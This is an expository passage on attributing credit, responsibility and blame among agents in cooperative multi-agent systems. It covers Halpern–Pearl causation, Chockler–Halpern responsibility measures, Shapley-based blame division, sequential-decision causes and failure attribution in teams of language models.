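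This answer depends on what the model of the situation includes. If it includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both children are causes. The two robots pose the same problem. If robot 1 reaches the alarm first, robot 2 presses a switch that is already off. The team earns 10 whichever robot arrives first, so credit based only on the reward table can't distinguish between the robots. To find which one caused the reward, an investigator needs a record of what happened between their actions and the reward.

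Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on a model an advantage, because people in court also argue about which description of events is right. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept that this dependence makes judgements of actual causation subjective, and ask what makes a model appropriate.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turn the yes-or-no verdict into a number. If an investigator must change at least $k$ other facts before the outcome depends on an action, that action's degree of responsibility is

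$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

An action that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the both-needed game, the outcome already depends on each agent, so $k = 0$ and each has a degree of 1. In the one-suffices game, the outcome depends on an agent only if its teammate idles, so $k = 1$ and each has a degree of 1/2.

The main example in "Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people must change their votes before any one vote can decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the first election and 1.83 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

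The measure also ignores the size of a contribution. In the additive game, agent 1 adds 6 and agent 2 adds 4, but both have a degree of 1 for the team's earning exactly 10. The result depends on how the investigator states the outcome:

| Outcome to explain in the additive game | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The team earned 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The team earned at least 5 | 1 | 0 |
| The team earned something | 1/2 | 1/2 |

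Agent 2 has no responsibility for the team earning at least 5, because agent 1 earns 6 alone and agent 2 earns only 4. A Shapley value or difference reward is more informative here about how much each agent earned.

#### Responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent believed before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each thought all ten were equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

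An agent's degree of blame is its expected responsibility, given its beliefs. For example, a robot in the one-suffices game may think that its teammate is as likely to work as to idle. If the robot works, its responsibility for stopping the alarm will be 1/2 if the teammate also works and 1 if the teammate idles, so its degree of blame, or in this case praise, is 3/4. For harmful outcomes, Chockler and Halpern note that a court may consider what someone should have known instead of what they knew. They leave moral responsibility out of their definitions because it also depends on intentions and on what else the person could have done.

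There is some evidence that the measure resembles ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each player's count was from the correct one.

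### Gaps between credit and cause

The default action, like duplication, can make a training credit differ from a causal judgement. If the default is to idle, an idle agent's difference reward is always zero, so it never receives blame for failing to act. Suppose agent 1 works and agent 2 idles in the both-needed game. The team earns 0, and both difference rewards are 0. Yet agent 2's idling is a but-for cause of the failure, since the team would have earned 10 if agent 2 had worked. COMA does detect this. If agent 2 works half the time, its advantage for idling is −5, while agent 1's advantage is 0. Anyone using difference rewards to find free-riders should therefore also compute them with working as the default.

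#### The run that happened

Credits also tend to average over many possible runs. Suppose a planning model writes a plan that leads to the right answer 80% of the time, while its other plans succeed 40% of the time. The plan deserves positive credit even in a run where the solver makes a mistake and gets the answer wrong. Training requires this kind of credit, but it doesn't show whether a different plan would have led to the right answer in that run.

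Answering that question requires holding chance events fixed, and the usual model of a cooperative task doesn't specify how to do this because it gives only the probability of each result. Suppose an agent picks the left of two doors, each of which leads to success half the time, and fails. A single coin toss might decide the result behind both doors, in which case the right door would have failed too. Or the toss might always make one door succeed and the other fail, in which case the right door would have succeeded. Both accounts produce the same statistics, so recording more runs can't show which is correct.

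Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add noise variables to the model, so that the agents' choices and the noise values together determine each result. They warn that the choice of model can strongly affect claims about causes. Their experiments use Gumbel-max models, which rule out one kind of counterintuitive answer. With software, an investigator may be able to avoid choosing a model. If the program saved the random numbers it used, rerunning it with the same numbers shows what it would have done under different conditions.

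#### Learned models

Credits computed with a learned critic include the critic's errors, which tests by Chen and colleagues and by Moghaddasi showed can be large. Training can tolerate errors that cancel out over thousands of updates, but someone who blames an agent for the outcome of a single run can't rely on the errors cancelling out.

Pina and colleagues use Granger causality, which, despite its name, shows only that one thing helps predict another. In one of their tasks, agents cut down trees together, and each tree requires a certain number of agents. An agent receives the reward for a felled tree only if, just beforehand, it could see a tree and enough agents, including itself, to cut one down. Seeing these things may predict the reward, but it doesn't show that the agent helped cut down the tree.

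#### What credits can establish

Despite these gaps, credits can be useful evidence if the investigator knows how the method calculated them. In a one-step task, a nonzero exact difference reward proves that the agent's action made a difference compared with the default, even if its teammates' actions mattered too.

If adding an agent to a subteam never lowers the team reward, an agent with an exact Shapley value of zero adds nothing to any subteam. Its action therefore made no difference compared with the default action, whichever teammates had also been absent. A difference reward of zero rules out less, because the agent's action could still have mattered if a redundant teammate had been absent.

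Averages are also the right evidence for some decisions. A manager choosing which robot to repair cares more about each robot's contribution over a thousand shifts than about its part in one accident. But the same averages can mislead when used to decide which robot caused that accident.

### Dividing blame for a team's losses

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, avoid the problem of an idle default by comparing agents with the best they could have done. Their question is how to divide blame for the return that the team lost, rather than how to help the agents learn. If $J(\pi)$ is the team's expected return under its actual policies and $J(\pi^*)$ is the highest possible, the loss is

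$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$$

For any group of agents $S$, the recoverable loss $\Delta_S$ is the most that the group could have added by changing its own policies while everyone else's stayed the same. The paper compares several ways to turn these numbers into blame:

- Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have recovered alone.
- The Shapley value works as before, but with recoverable losses in place of team rewards.
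- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have recovered.
- Average participation, the authors' own method, splits each group's recoverable loss equally among the members that matter to some group, then averages over all groups.

The next table applies these definitions to the three games when both agents idle and the team loses 10.

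| | Additive | Both-needed | One-suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 6 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| Shapley value | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 6 and 4 | 0 and 0 | any split of 10 |
| Average participation | 3.67 and 3 | 1.67 and 1.67 | 5 and 5 |

In the both-needed game, each agent's marginal contribution to the loss is zero, because neither could have prevented it by changing its action alone. In the one-suffices game, either agent could have prevented the loss of 10 alone, so each is assigned 10 points of blame, for a total of 20.

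#### Properties that conflict

Triantafyllou and colleagues judge the methods by several desirable properties. Efficiency, symmetry and invariance are Shapley axioms applied to the loss instead of the reward, with invariance corresponding to nullity. Validity requires only that the total blame not exceed the loss. Performance monotonicity, which they introduce, requires that an agent's blame not rise if it switches to a policy at least as good for the team, given what its teammates do.

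There is a proof that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The Shapley value satisfies the first three but not performance monotonicity.

The both-needed game shows why. Suppose each worker lowers the team's reward by 2, and agent 2 idles. The team earns −2 if agent 1 works and 0 if it idles, so idling is better given what agent 2 does. But agent 1's Shapley blame is 1 if it works and 3 if it idles, because working gives agent 2 the chance to complete the job. Marginal contribution and average participation give the opposite ranking. Marginal contribution assigns agent 1 a blame of 2 for working and 0 for idling, and average participation assigns 2 for working and 1 for idling.

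The Shapley value may be a reasonable way to assign blame here, since many people would blame an agent less for trying than for giving up. But if agents learn to avoid blame, it would create a poor incentive by encouraging agent 1 to keep working beside a teammate that never helps.

#### Tests of the blame methods

In one experiment, two agents control the same figure on a grid. The first agent chooses a direction, and the second can override that choice but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent plans with a model of the first, and the experimenters varied how accurate that model was. Under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value, the second agent received the least blame when its model was correct.

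In another test, four agents all choose the wrong action, and at least $m$ of them must change their action to fix the failure. The table shows the total blame each method's formula assigns, as a percentage of the loss. It includes the Banzhaf index, which is the plain average from the storeroom example.

| Agents that must change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 400% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
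| Max-efficient rationality | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Banzhaf index | 50% | 150% | 150% | 50% |
| Average participation | 100% | 73% | 33% | 7% |

These totals fit the results Triantafyllou and colleagues describe. Average participation never assigns too much blame, but when all four agents must change, it leaves 93% of the loss unexplained.

"On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making" also covers cases where the investigator doesn't know the agents' policies exactly. Its principle of Blackstone consistency requires that uncertainty about policies never increase an agent's blame. The principle is named after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to satisfy it is to calculate the agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and use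 the lowest value. In the paper's experiments, using a single best estimate of the policies typically blamed an agent too much, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Using the lowest value never blamed an agent too much, but it assigned less blame in total as uncertainty grew.

No method is best for every purpose, according to the paper. All of these methods evaluate policies by their expected return, so they can't identify the decision that caused a particular failure.

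### Causes in a sequence of decisions

The 2022 paper by the same authors examines particular failures. When agents act in sequence, changing one decision can change what later agents see and do, which causes problems for both the but-for test and Halpern and Pearl's definition. The paper uses Halpern's 2015 version of that definition, which lets an investigator hold other actions at their actual values but not change them.

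Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss an example in which an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water isn't poisoned yet. The assassin poisons it at the first chance. The victim would have survived only if the assassin had passed up both chances, so the but-for test treats the poisoning and the later decision not to poison as the joint cause of death. They object that the later decision should not count, because the assassin would have faced a different situation if the water had still been clean.

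In a second example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine, and an assassin who sees this poisons the other drink. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard is a cause of the victim's death, because the victim would have survived if the bodyguard had picked the other drink and the assassin's choice had stayed fixed. But the assassin would have switched drinks too. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers how normal the imagined circumstances are. According to the 2022 paper, nothing counts as a cause of the death under this refinement, not even the assassin's action.

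The paper's own definition divides a but-for group of actions into the cause and background conditions. An action belongs to the cause if the agent taking it would have had the same information in the altered run. Otherwise, it is only a background condition. Under this definition, the cause is the poisoning alone in the first example and the assassin's action alone in the second.

#### Rewarding a persistent culprit

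Chockler and Halpern's measure has a similar difficulty with repeated attempts. The assassin with two chances is assigned a degree of responsibility equal to 1/2, because the investigator must also block the second attempt. An assassin who would have tried only once is assigned 1. An agent could therefore reduce its measured responsibility by being ready to attempt the same harm again.

Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own background conditions out of the count, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. They also take a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, counting a cause as zero if the agent takes no part in it, whereas the original measure uses only the cause that gives the agent the highest degree.

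They tested the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards to win prizes. Two agents with fixed rules played against two opponents, with four to eight cards per player. For each number of cards, they analysed 50 games that the agents lost or drew and searched for changes that would have made the agents win.

Even a simple game can have many explanations for its outcome. One five-card draw had 19, each a minimal set of changes that would have led to a win. When the weights counted only distinct causes, one agent had most of the responsibility. As they also counted the different ways to change each action, the background conditions and the size of the improvement, most of the responsibility gradually shifted to the other agent.

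With six cards, the two agents make 12 decisions between them. In most of these games, Halpern and Pearl's definition treated at least two decisions as causes even though the agent would have had different information in the altered run. The but-for test did this for at least three. Correcting these and related faults changed the agents' responsibility in a single game by at most 50% to 112% in total, depending on the measure. The results show that the choice of definition matters, but not that the new definition is right, because the older ones fail by a standard chosen in the same paper that proposes the new one.

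The method also needs full knowledge of the agents' policies and of every random event, and it searches all alternative actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces this exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the most promising alternatives.

#### Effects that pass through other agents

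An action may matter mainly because of how others respond to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines the part of an action's effect on the outcome that passes through a chosen set of agents. In the earlier version of the additive game where agent 2 works more often after seeing agent 1 work, agent 1's work raises the expected reward by 7.6, from 2 to 9.6. Of this gain, 6 comes directly from agent 1 and 1.6 through agent 2.

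The paper gives conditions under which data can reveal such an effect, and an algorithm to estimate it. It does not resolve how to handle hidden factors that influence both the action and the outcome. The distinction helps an investigator tell an agent that did damage itself from one that misled its teammates.

### Failures in teams of language models

Teams of language models leave long written logs, so an obvious way to find the agent that caused a failure is to have another model read the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When to test this. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred.

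Among three automated methods, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for finding the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were not accurate enough for practical use either. These results date from May 2025 and don't show what current systems can do, because much stronger models have appeared since.

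The gap between the two scores makes sense because a log usually has many more steps than agents. An engineer who knows only which agent failed may still have to read everything that agent wrote to find the faulty step.

A label of this kind suits failures with one decisive mistake. If two agents make separate mistakes and either would have ruined the answer, correcting only one doesn't help. This is the one-suffices game with a bad outcome, and a label that names a single agent leaves out one of the causes.

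A log records only the run that happened, so a judge reading it has to guess what would have followed from a different message. If the system can restart from its record, an investigator can test the guess by correcting the suspect message and letting the team continue several times. If the team still fails about as often, the message was probably not decisive on its own. Few training methods provide such tests for single messages. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems up to May 2026 and found only one, Chen and colleagues' C3, that explicitly estimates this kind of credit.

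Finding which agent caused an outcome is harder in larger teams. Zhang cites the developer's report that Kimi K2.6, a commercial system, can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. In a team of that size, removing any one agent may change nothing, even if the agents together caused the outcome. Testing every pair of 300 agents would take 44,850 comparisons, and the smallest group whose removal would change the outcome may be much larger than a pair.

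When 1,001 people vote unanimously, every voter is a cause with the same degree of responsibility, 1/501, so the degrees don't single anyone out either. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can treat low degrees as a sign of fault tolerance, because no single component is critical. The redundancy that makes a team fault tolerant therefore also makes it harder to hold any one agent responsible.
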